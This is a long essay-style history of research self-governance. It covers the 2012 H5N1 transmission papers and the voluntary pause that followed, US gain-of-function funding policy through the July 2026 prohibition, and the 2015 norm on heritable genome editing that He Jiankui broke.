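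Redaction was meant to make the paper safer, but it also created a legal obstacle by giving a second government a say over where the paper could go. David Heymann, chairman of Britain's Health Protection Agency, described the problem at the same workshop, whose proceedings the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council published. The Dutch government had required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript under European Union law because part of the results was to be left out of the published version. The Netherlands and other member states questioned the European rules and asked WHO to help resolve the matter.

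The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It also heard from the authors and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus's spread. This time it recommended, unanimously, that Kawaoka's paper be published in full and, by 12 votes to 6, that the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper be published after further scientific review and revision.

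The majority gave two main reasons. First, the revised papers did not appear to contain information that anyone could misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January, by contrast, board members had written that one team's virus spread efficiently while remaining highly pathogenic. Second, the majority cited new evidence from the field that knowing particular mutations could help with surveillance. It still regarded the papers as dual-use research of concern, and said it would need to reconsider if anyone added the information needed to make a virus with both properties.

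The board's first decision was defensible on the facts as it understood them, but its understanding of a central fact changed after more people discussed the data with the authors. Experts on a closed panel can overestimate or underestimate a danger, and redaction would have made it harder for others to correct them. The options had also narrowed by March, because WHO's advisers had found that the compromise the board recommended in December, between publishing everything and publishing nothing, would not work.

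*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the effort to withhold the details delayed them by about half a year. The delay gave health officials time to prepare the public, as participants at the Geneva meeting had asked. But influenza has no equivalent of a software company that can repair a flaw in a few days while everyone else waits. The people who could use the warning were spread across health ministries, vaccine makers and veterinary laboratories, and reaching them in confidence would have required a system that was already in place before the papers were written.

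### Sixty days that became a year

The pause in experiments began while the dispute over publication continued. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that for 60 days they would do no research with highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other research on H5N1 could continue. NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other US agencies that did or funded such research said they would also observe the pause.

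Like the Berg letter of 1974, the statement defined the forbidden work narrowly enough for a virologist to recognise it. The signatories of 1974 had asked scientists throughout the world to join them, whereas those of 2012 made a promise about their own laboratories. The influenza researchers were also more defensive. Berg and his colleagues had wanted someone to find out whether the hazards were real. The influenza researchers described a "perceived fear" that a virus might escape, assured the public that their laboratories were safe, and said that they needed time to explain the benefits of the work, though they added that governments needed time to find solutions.

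The NSABB's members had discussed a different moratorium, one on broadly communicating the results of such experiments until people agreed how to balance academic freedom against public safety. The researchers' statement did not mention publication. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, nonetheless helped promote the pause, according to a *Science* news report cited by CIDRAP. Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that he and his fellow organisers were worried about a government move to stop their research.

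Some virologists thought they should never have agreed to the pause. In Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013), a virologist called it ill-conceived and said its purpose had been to quell concern. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who directed the Minnesota centre, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was far too short to agree on an international plan and put it into effect. Fauci considered 60 days a reasonable start, after which they would reassess.

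Osterholm was right about the timetable. Participants at the Geneva meeting recommended in February that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. The pause no longer had a fixed end date, and the new condition was hard to meet because each country had its own authorities. The 1974 moratorium had led to a conference where participants could decide on terms, which an NIH committee promptly adopted as interim rules. Nobody in 2012 could have adopted rules for the Netherlands, Japan, Canada, China and the United States together.

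A Dutch advisory commission told its government that the precautions in Erasmus's original permit were still adequate. The permit required biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, with extra measures. Canada's public health agency had already decided that H5N1 able to spread efficiently between people belonged in level 4, the highest. The United States had not chosen a level by the autumn.

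### The argument over resuming

In October 2012 the journal *mBio* published a set of commentaries on whether to continue the pause. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that it had served its purpose, because the two papers had been published, the researchers had explained their safety measures, and some governments had set their conditions. Adolfo García-Sastre, of Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, had helped organise the pause. The three wrote that scientists in those countries should resume and the rest should wait for their own governments. They considered it unreasonable to hold up everyone until the last country had decided.

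They also hoped that more experiments would show how readily H5N1 adapts to mammals, which mutations surveillance laboratories should look for, and whether the virus becomes less deadly as it adapts. They admitted that basic research might not yield immediate applications. They promised to take part in the wider debate about oversight, ethics and misuse, but said that it concerned all infectious disease research and so was no reason to keep one kind of influenza experiment on hold.

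Fauci had publicly defended the research from the start. Ten days after NIH asked for the redactions, he and the heads of NIH and its vaccine research centre wrote a newspaper article titled *Dangerous flu virus research a risk worth taking*. In October he still believed that the benefits outweighed the risks, but he thought the pause should continue until there were answers to critical policy questions about the rationale for such experiments and how to report their results. In *Research on Highly Pathogenic H5N1 Influenza Virus* (Fauci, 2012), he wrote that many groups, including the general public, had to discuss and understand the risks and benefits. He also warned, according to CIDRAP's *Experts ponder H5N1 research moratorium issues* (2012), that the discussions might end in broad agreement that scientists should not do certain experiments at all.

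The three virologists and Fauci thus disagreed more about the purpose of the pause than about the value of the research. The virologists were asking whether a competent national authority had approved the conditions in a given laboratory. Fauci wanted people beyond those proposing an experiment to help judge whether it was worth doing.

Others wanted outside reviewers with more power. Marc Lipsitch and Barry Bloom, of Harvard's school of public health, called for an explicit analysis of risks and benefits before anyone funded work on a potential pandemic pathogen. They proposed that a US government-wide agency review the proposals, and that global guidelines cover laboratories elsewhere. Ian Lipkin of Columbia University suggested that WHO or a similar body write the safety requirements. He accepted that the laboratories then doing the work were excellent, but worried about less experienced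 groups that might follow them, a concern that resembles the unilateralist's curse.

Stanley Falkow, who had taken part in Asilomar, also wanted the pause to continue, but he thought that working scientists and their professional societies should devise the rules. He credited the earlier effort's success partly to the inclusion of non-scientists, though Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, might have said that this overstated their role.

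At the US workshop, Ann Arvin, Stanford's dean of research, described a difficulty with relying on outside judges. Within a university, the person who best understands a risky experiment is often the one proposing it. A committee can hire experts from elsewhere, but in a small field those experts may do similar work. Arvin also admitted that researchers can appear self-serving when they tell the public that future harm is hard to predict, even if they are right.

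Much of the disagreement was about how useful the results would be. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, argued in 2013 that influenza has too many evolutionary routes to a pandemic for anyone to guess which it will take, so a list of mutations would be of little use for surveillance. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, replied in effect that the variety was a reason to learn more, since each finding gave health laboratories something else to look for. Wain-Hobson's objection is stronger against the later experiments than the first two. Before 2011 scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread between mammals at all, and learning that it could was valuable even if the particular mutations were not. Each further route discovered adds less, but every experiment carries a risk of an accident.

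### The end of the pause and what it achieved

On 23 January 2013 forty researchers, the original 39 and one more, declared the pause over after a year and three days. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that its aims had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others. They argued that researchers with approval from their governments and institutions had a "public-health responsibility" to resume work. Researchers in countries that had not reached a decision should wait, they said, including those in the United States and those doing US-funded research abroad. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* lists the Netherlands, Canada and China among the places where work could restart.

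The signatories argued in closing that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible H5N1 might emerge in nature anyway. This argument is incomplete because, although a natural threat makes useful knowledge more valuable, the signatories also had to show that these experiments would reduce the threat by more than they added to it, and their critics did not think they had.

The signatories appear to have kept their promise, as published accounts do not identify anyone who broke it. The most doubtful case is a paper from the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China. Its timing looked suspicious because it appeared in *Science* in May 2013, barely three months after the pause ended. A team led by Chen Hualan, who had signed the letter ending the pause, had combined genes from H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain to make hybrid viruses called reassortants. Some of these spread through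 the air between guinea pigs.

Chen's team said it had finished all the experiments before the pause began and had held off testing the viruses in ferrets because of it, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013). If so, the group complied and gave up an obvious next step. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the only evidence for the dates is the team's own account. The dates matter because the pause covered creating viruses more transmissible in any mammal, so making these hybrids in 2012 would have been a breach. The South China Morning Post described the pause more narrowly, as one on transmission studies in ferrets, which would have left out guinea pigs.

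The dates did not settle the matter for David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and NSABB member, who thought a wider group of scientists and others should have discussed the experiments before anyone did them. The signatories could not meet that objection by complying with the pause, because they had never promised to consult anyone about work they had already done.

Another limit was that the pause affected only the signatories and people who received or sought US public money, as Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who took no position on the research itself, stressed in *The Moratorium on H5N1 Bioengineering Research* (2013). Military laboratories, amateurs and other scientists could carry on. This gap was smaller than it sounds because few groups could do such work and the leading ones had signed, but it grows as the techniques spread.

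Whether the pause lasted long enough depends on what it was for. The researchers had wanted time to explain themselves and to let governments review their policies, and they judged that they had used it well. By Fauci's standard, the pause ended too early. Arms Control Law's *Lifting the Moratorium on “Gain-of-Function” Scientific Research on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* notes that the end of the pause was announced before the US government had finished its new rules and without clear agreement on the main questions. The people who wanted to resume the experiments also decided when the conditions for resuming had been met.

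Sandman's harshest criticism was that the organisers had never wanted much discussion and that the pause was "a communication strategy" meant to reassure people. As evidence he cited the agenda of a US government workshop in December 2012, which fitted 73 speakers, moderators and panellists into sixteen and a half hours, or less than 14 minutes each even without breaks. The agenda suggests that outsiders had little chance to pursue an argument, but it does not establish why the researchers stopped work. Relman, himself a critic of the experiments, thought the year had produced useful discussion and greater awareness, along with antipathy and polarisation.

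The pause probably reduced risk only slightly. The details of both original experiments were in print by June 2012, so it did little to prevent deliberate misuse. It did remove a year of opportunities for accidents in this research. Gryphon Scientific's highest estimate of the chance of a pandemic in the United States from all such US research was 0.1% a year, so even on that estimate, halting part of the research for a year would have averted only a very small chance of one, though that is still worth something. The pause also delayed whatever the experiments would have taught by a year, and nobody has measured that loss either.

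Safer working practices could have continued after the pause ended. In July 2012 WHO issued nonbinding guidance on laboratory safety. In the United States, the NIH committee that grew out of the recombinant DNA dispute recommended extra precautions, including working in pairs, vaccination, and staying away from susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus. It rejected a biosafety level 4 requirement because so few laboratories could meet it. These measures would reduce the chance of an accident, but they did not address whether an experiment was worth doing.

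The researchers created no lasting rule or institution. Arms Control Law found it hard to identify any material change in how H5N1 research was handled, because national authorities decided what to allow both before and after the controversy. The change came from the largest funder, the US Department of Health and Human Services. On 21 February 2013, four weeks after the virologists declared their pause over, it issued criteria that certain H5N1 experiments had to meet to receive its funding.

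## From voluntary pause to funding rule: gain-of-function research, 2014–2026

The February 2013 criteria let the agency that paid for H5N1 experiments, rather than the virologists who did them, decide which ones deserved funding. Over the next thirteen years, the US government halted funding for a wider group of experiments, replaced the halt with case-by-case review, and finally refused to fund some kinds of experiment.

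Unlike the virologists' pause of 2012, a funding pause does not depend on the researchers' consent. A funder can stop work that the researchers consider safe, choose which projects to exempt, and continue the pause long after the researchers want to resume. It also receives proposals and progress reports, so it has some idea of who is doing what. But it cannot stop work paid for by private money or another government's grants.

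### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled anthrax bacteria that colleagues wrongly believed they had killed. In July, scientists clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox virus dating from the 1950s. The same month, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent poultry researchers a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they weakened the virologists' 2012 assurance that the public could trust the best laboratories.

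In the summer of 2014, two groups of scientists disagreed over whether to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included Marc Lipsitch, wanted the experiments curtailed until their risks and benefits had been quantified and compared with those of safer ways to answer the same questions. Scientists for Science replied that trained people in regulated laboratories could do the work safely, and that nobody could understand dangerous microbes without studying them.

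The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated that one laboratory doing such experiments for one year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier put the danger from his own work at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the record of infections in high-containment laboratories generally, whereas Fouchier lowered his estimate for each extra precaution at his own laboratory, such as vaccinating staff, and multiplied the reductions together. That multiplication is sound only if the precautions fail independently, but a careless or badly run laboratory may neglect several at once.

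On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that federal agencies would give no new money for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The government also asked everyone already doing such experiments, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily.

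The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH eventually let ten continue, which left eight on influenza and three on MERS without funding. Some researchers had been trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice to test treatments in an animal, and this counted as making the virus more harmful in a mammal. The definition of covered research was probably too wide, since NIH exempted nearly half the projects it had stopped, but the exemptions also show that the process allowed mistakes to be corrected.

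### Three years of study and a little-used review

The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. Gryphon Scientific produced a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and Selgelid wrote an ethical analysis. In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely experiments expected to yield a pathogen both highly virulent and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.

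NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. An institute that wanted to fund a project first judged whether the work was likely to produce a pathogen of the kind the NSABB described. If so, it sent the proposal to a departmental panel, which considered whether the laboratory was competent, whether a safer method was possible, and how the risks compared with the benefits. Vaccine development and surveillance of natural viruses were exempt.

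In its first five years the panel reviewed three projects. It approved the first two, which came from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The public learned of these approvals from a 2019 news report in *Science*, because the department had not published the reviews or the reviewers' names.

So few reviews might mean that few dangerous experiments were proposed, or that institutes eager to fund research seldom referred it for review. Outsiders could not tell which, because no one independent checked the proposals that institutes chose not to send. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still did not always share key information about its risk reviews, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by an AI model.

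### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy for research on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy would require special review for more experiments than before, but for fewer than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the previous year.

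Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects. In an essay described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024), he, Inglesby and Anita Cicero argued that the policy would do much to improve oversight. But the university staff who had to apply it complained that its wording was ambiguous and that it lacked practical detail.

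This disagreement was never settled. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

### The suspension of 2025

In June 2025 NIH gave its grantees a definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition, reproduced in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covered any research that made a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with no threshold for how harmful the result had to be. Grantees had 13 days to report any work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

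The suspension affected much more than influenza and coronavirus research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 organisations. It complained that NIH had halted tuberculosis experiments that had been standard for more than 40 years, and that agency staff disagreed about what the order meant (ASM, 2025).

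Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter control for over a decade, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought it was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. The suspended tuberculosis grants suggest that they were right, at least about how NIH first applied the order.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement was due in early September 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later, and the government released it on 28 July. It ends federal funding for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

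1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules;
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
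6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or serious losses in agriculture. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes appeared in the 2004 National Research Council report that popularized the phrase "dual use dilemma". That report proposed reviewing such experiments, whereas the new policy rules out funding them.

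A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive money after independent review. The dividing line depends on how likely a listed outcome is:

| Likelihood of a listed outcome with serious consequences | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Available without the special review |
| More than trivial, in the judgement of relevant experts | Possible after independent review |
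| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim or has already occurred | Prohibited |

The policy gives no figure for "substantial" and no worked examples. A common way to study drug resistance in tuberculosis is to grow the bacteria with a drug and see which mutations let them survive. This deliberately produces the third outcome, so whether the policy forbids it depends on whether the resistant bacteria could seriously harm society. Experts could argue either way, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, but resistant strains are much harder to treat. The Berg letter of 1974 dealt with a similar difficulty by exempting combinations of antibiotic resistance that already existed in nature, but the 2026 definition has no such exemption.

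According to a footnote, readers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its potential harm. This adds to the uncertainty because an experiment's benefits might then help determine whether it counts as dangerous in the first place.

### Review and penalties

Federal agencies must set up one review body for the whole government, with experts in fields that include microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, and should normally answer within 90 days. These requirements address two of the main complaints about P3CO. The body also assesses projects in place of the institute that wants to fund them, but its members include officials, it only makes recommendations, and the funding agency still makes the final decision.

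Its task is narrower than the P3CO panel's. That panel could decide that creating a dangerous virus was worth the risk, as it did for Kawaoka and Fouchier. The new body must make sure a project does not amount to prohibited research, changing the experiments if necessary.

Before applying for funding, a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) must state in writing whether the project belongs to either category. If an experiment is later found to meet the prohibited definition, the investigator must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. After a violation, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a false certification may also expose an institution to a claim under the False Claims Act,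 which the government uses against those who obtain its money by deception.

These penalties can apply to a researcher who merely failed to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous. Competent scientists can disagree about whether a result is dangerous even after seeing it, as the dispute over mousepox showed. Many will probably declare too much and risk delay, or choose a safer subject, rather than risk their careers by declaring too little.

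### The case for and against the policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, justifies the prohibition in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* by describing the work as carrying the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". A definition based on outcomes also covers agents that no one has listed, including ones that do not exist yet.

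ASM responded the next day that the definitions were broad, the line between the two categories ambiguous and the penalties high. It said it supported strong oversight but expected the bans to weaken the country's preparation for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Safer facilities would reduce accidents but would not prevent someone from misusing a published method.

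Wain-Hobson, who doubted the value of the bird flu experiments in 2013, thinks the policy is excellent. His *Headwinds and harm* challenges its opponents to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair demand of people who want to create new pandemic viruses. It is a weaker argument against ASM, whose main examples are tuberculosis studies that few people would have called dangerous gain-of-function research before 2025. The two sides are arguing about different parts of what the definition may cover.

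Lipsitch no longer belongs clearly to either camp. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of applying the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The penalties are likely to have that effect, but they do not prove that anyone intended it.

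### Private money, other countries and computer models

A university that accepts federal money for the life sciences must check all its life science research against the definitions and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others pay for. The government "strongly" encourages the university to stop such work but does not forbid it. An institution that takes no federal money doesn't have to follow the rules, but ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

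The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress, and they leave private funding to a working group of federal agencies. The gap already existed in 2022, when the NSABB was considering how to extend oversight and one member said that enforcement was "beyond our charge", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent oversight board.

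The policy treats foreign research more severely than domestic research. It bars federal money for any life science research in a "country of concern", even if the research is harmless. For research in other countries, the funding agency has to assess the danger and the quality of local oversight. Foreign laboratories can still continue with their own governments' money.

Purely computational work is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new virus, but the rules apply as soon as a proposal includes plans to make it. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology rather than restrict the design stage, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exclusion spares much ordinary research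 but leaves a possible route for misuse, since someone outside the rules can build a published design.

### Had the policy taken effect by November 2026?

The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' detailed guidance by 17 November, 120 days after the policy's date. An earlier passage in the policy allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and states that the suspended projects will stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist.

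No public sign of the NIH guidance had appeared by 24 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, included NIH notices issued as late as 16 November but still had the gain-of-function policy under "future" changes, with advice to keep watching for guidance. The list can lag by some days, so it does not prove that NIH missed the deadline. If the guidance had not appeared, the suspension had lasted more than eighteen months, though it began with a promise of new rules in four months.

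### Did weak self-governance bring on the ban?

Berg and Singer argued that molecular biologists had avoided restrictive laws in the 1970s by being forthright about the hazards. It seems to follow that virologists made a ban more likely by doing less. They had ended their pause in 2013 on their own judgement, many had resisted outside review, and the process that followed examined three projects in five years. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, argued in a 2026 New York Times essay that the country needed binding rules, enforced by neither scientists nor their funders. The Defender, a campaigning outlet, describes her essay in *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*.

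The timing fits this explanation poorly. Critics had been making most of these complaints since 2012, and for years they obtained only a temporary pause and a light review. The new factors after 2019 were the pandemic and the dispute over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory in Wuhan. *Science* gave that dispute as a reason for the 2024 policy. The ban on harmless research in countries of concern also makes much more sense as a response to the Wuhan dispute and rivalry with China, since it has nothing to do with how virologists governed themselves.

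The pandemic alone does not explain the ban either. The Biden administration faced the same dispute and chose stricter review. The ban came under a new president, and even Wain-Hobson, who blames researchers for constant resistance, writes that it took "a new team at the NIH" to bring change. The politics were still bitter when the policy appeared. The next day, at a Senate hearing on his handling of the pandemic, Fauci repeatedly invoked his constitutional right not to answer questions (AP, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026).

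One of the grants for work in Wuhan is relevant to both explanations. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, the US non-profit that held the grant, whether its experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses fell under the funding pause. NIH accepted that they did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH also said that the viruses were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it. The episode is therefore not evidence that the research caused COVID-19, but it shows that NIH relied on a grantee to report its own results and later disagreed with it about whether it had done so promptly.

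Weak oversight thus made the ban easier to justify, but the pandemic and the change of government mostly caused it. NIH and its parent department were also largely responsible for the weak oversight, because by 2017 they, rather than the virologists, decided which experiments were reviewed. If the virologists had set up a demanding and open review of their own after 2012, officials would have found it harder to argue in 2025 that nobody was overseeing the research, though the ban on funding laboratories in China would probably have come anyway.

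## Standing norms without an end date: heritable genome editing and mirror life

The US funding policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the biologists best able to make one had already argued against doing so. They proposed a standing norm, a shared understanding that researchers should not do a kind of work until there is strong evidence that it is safe. A standing norm has no end date. The influenza pause of 2012, by contrast, began with a 60-day limit, and the Berg letter of 1974 led within seven months to a meeting that had to decide what came next. Supporters of a standing norm do not have to keep renewing it, but people can disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, and one researcher may decide alone that it is, as happened with heritable genome editing.

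### The 2015 statement on heritable editing

Genome editing changes chosen stretches of DNA in living cells, most often with a tool called CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, first described in 2012. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo, egg or sperm cell carries the change and can pass it on. Biologists call this germline or heritable editing. The tool may cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and a mistake could affect the child's descendants as well as the child.

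In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who chaired its organising committee, and Paul Berg, a member, had both signed the 1974 letter. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories could go on editing human embryos for research as long as the embryos were not used to start a pregnancy. The committee also wanted the question revisited regularly.

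Scientists can gather evidence on the first condition, but the second is much harder to apply because the committee did not specify whose consensus counted or who would announce it. The permitted research also made heritable editing easier to attempt, since a group that had learned to edit embryos needed little more than a fertility clinic to start a pregnancy with one. Doudna later suggested that heritable editing became inevitable once someone had used CRISPR on human embryos.

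In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable genome editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". It preferred national regulation and voluntary professional rules to an international ban. A British ethics council took a similar position in July 2018.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reconstructs how He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke the norm. Early in 2017 he told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he asked a hospital ethics committee to approve a plan to do so.

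He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, so that the children would resist infection throughout their lives. Washing the sperm before fertilisation already prevented the fathers from passing on HIV, so the children did not need editing for that purpose. Twin girls were born in October 2018. The news broke in late November, days before a second international summit, held in Hong Kong, where he revealed that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

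*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither girl had the exact change he had intended, and that the procedure had altered DNA elsewhere in their genomes. The editing therefore exposed the girls to risks without any obvious medical benefit.

Two days before He Jiankui's talk in Hong Kong, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked him whether he understood the principles in the 2017 and 2018 reports. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. Several people who helped write the 2017 report insist that he ignored them. But when a norm permits work under certain conditions, the person who wants to proceed is often the first to judge whether those conditions have been met. The influenza researchers similarly judged for themselves when they ended their pause in 2013, though there were forty of them and they announced their decision publicly before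 resuming work.

### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's public relations adviser, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known about the experiment or suspected it. Stephen Quake of Stanford, who had once supervised He Jiankui, advised against the experiment, then told him to get proper ethical approval when he seemed determined to go on. When Quake heard of the first pregnancy in April 2018, he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 explaining to He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, hoped a friendly relationship would slow He Jiankui down. Neither Porteus nor Hurlbut realised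 the trial was already under way.

Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, was closer to the work. Deem attended a meeting in June 2017 where couples discussed consent, although his lawyers said he never met the parents of the edited children. According to an update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, the news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Deem had regularly received trial data, which he denied through his lawyers. Rice investigated him, and he left the university. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut without publishing details of its review.

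Greely (2019) lists all five among the academics who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, 2018) that they had an ethical rather than a legal responsibility to speak up. Chen and colleagues agree that scientists have a professional duty to report such work, but explain why people kept quiet: scientists usually treat their correspondence as confidential, someone who exposes a colleague may lose collaborators, and there was no obvious place to report an experiment in another country. Chen and colleagues favour an international reporting mechanism.

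Private persuasion worked in 1971, when Robert Pollack contacted Berg about his tumour-virus experiment and Berg eventually stopped. It failed in Shenzhen because He Jiankui did not want to stop, and the people who disapproved had no agreed next step. Chen and colleagues think that earlier publicity could have prevented the births, since the experiment ended as soon as the public learned of it. People who knew before the first pregnancy could plausibly have prevented the births this way. Those who first heard in April 2018 were too late to prevent that pregnancy, but they might have prevented the later one.

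A confidential report to Chinese officials might have achieved less. The *People's Daily*, a leading official newspaper, published an article on its website celebrating the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it after the international outcry.

### The sentence and the calls for a moratorium

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China's 2003 ethical guidelines forbade implanting a genetically modified embryo but were not legally binding. Provincial investigators found that the group had forged ethics papers and had other people take blood tests in place of the couples, although Cohen notes that the investigators published no supporting documents. The sentence probably deters scientists in China, but the court did not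 enforce the 2015 norm directly. The government has since drafted rules that would require national review of high-risk techniques such as heritable editing.

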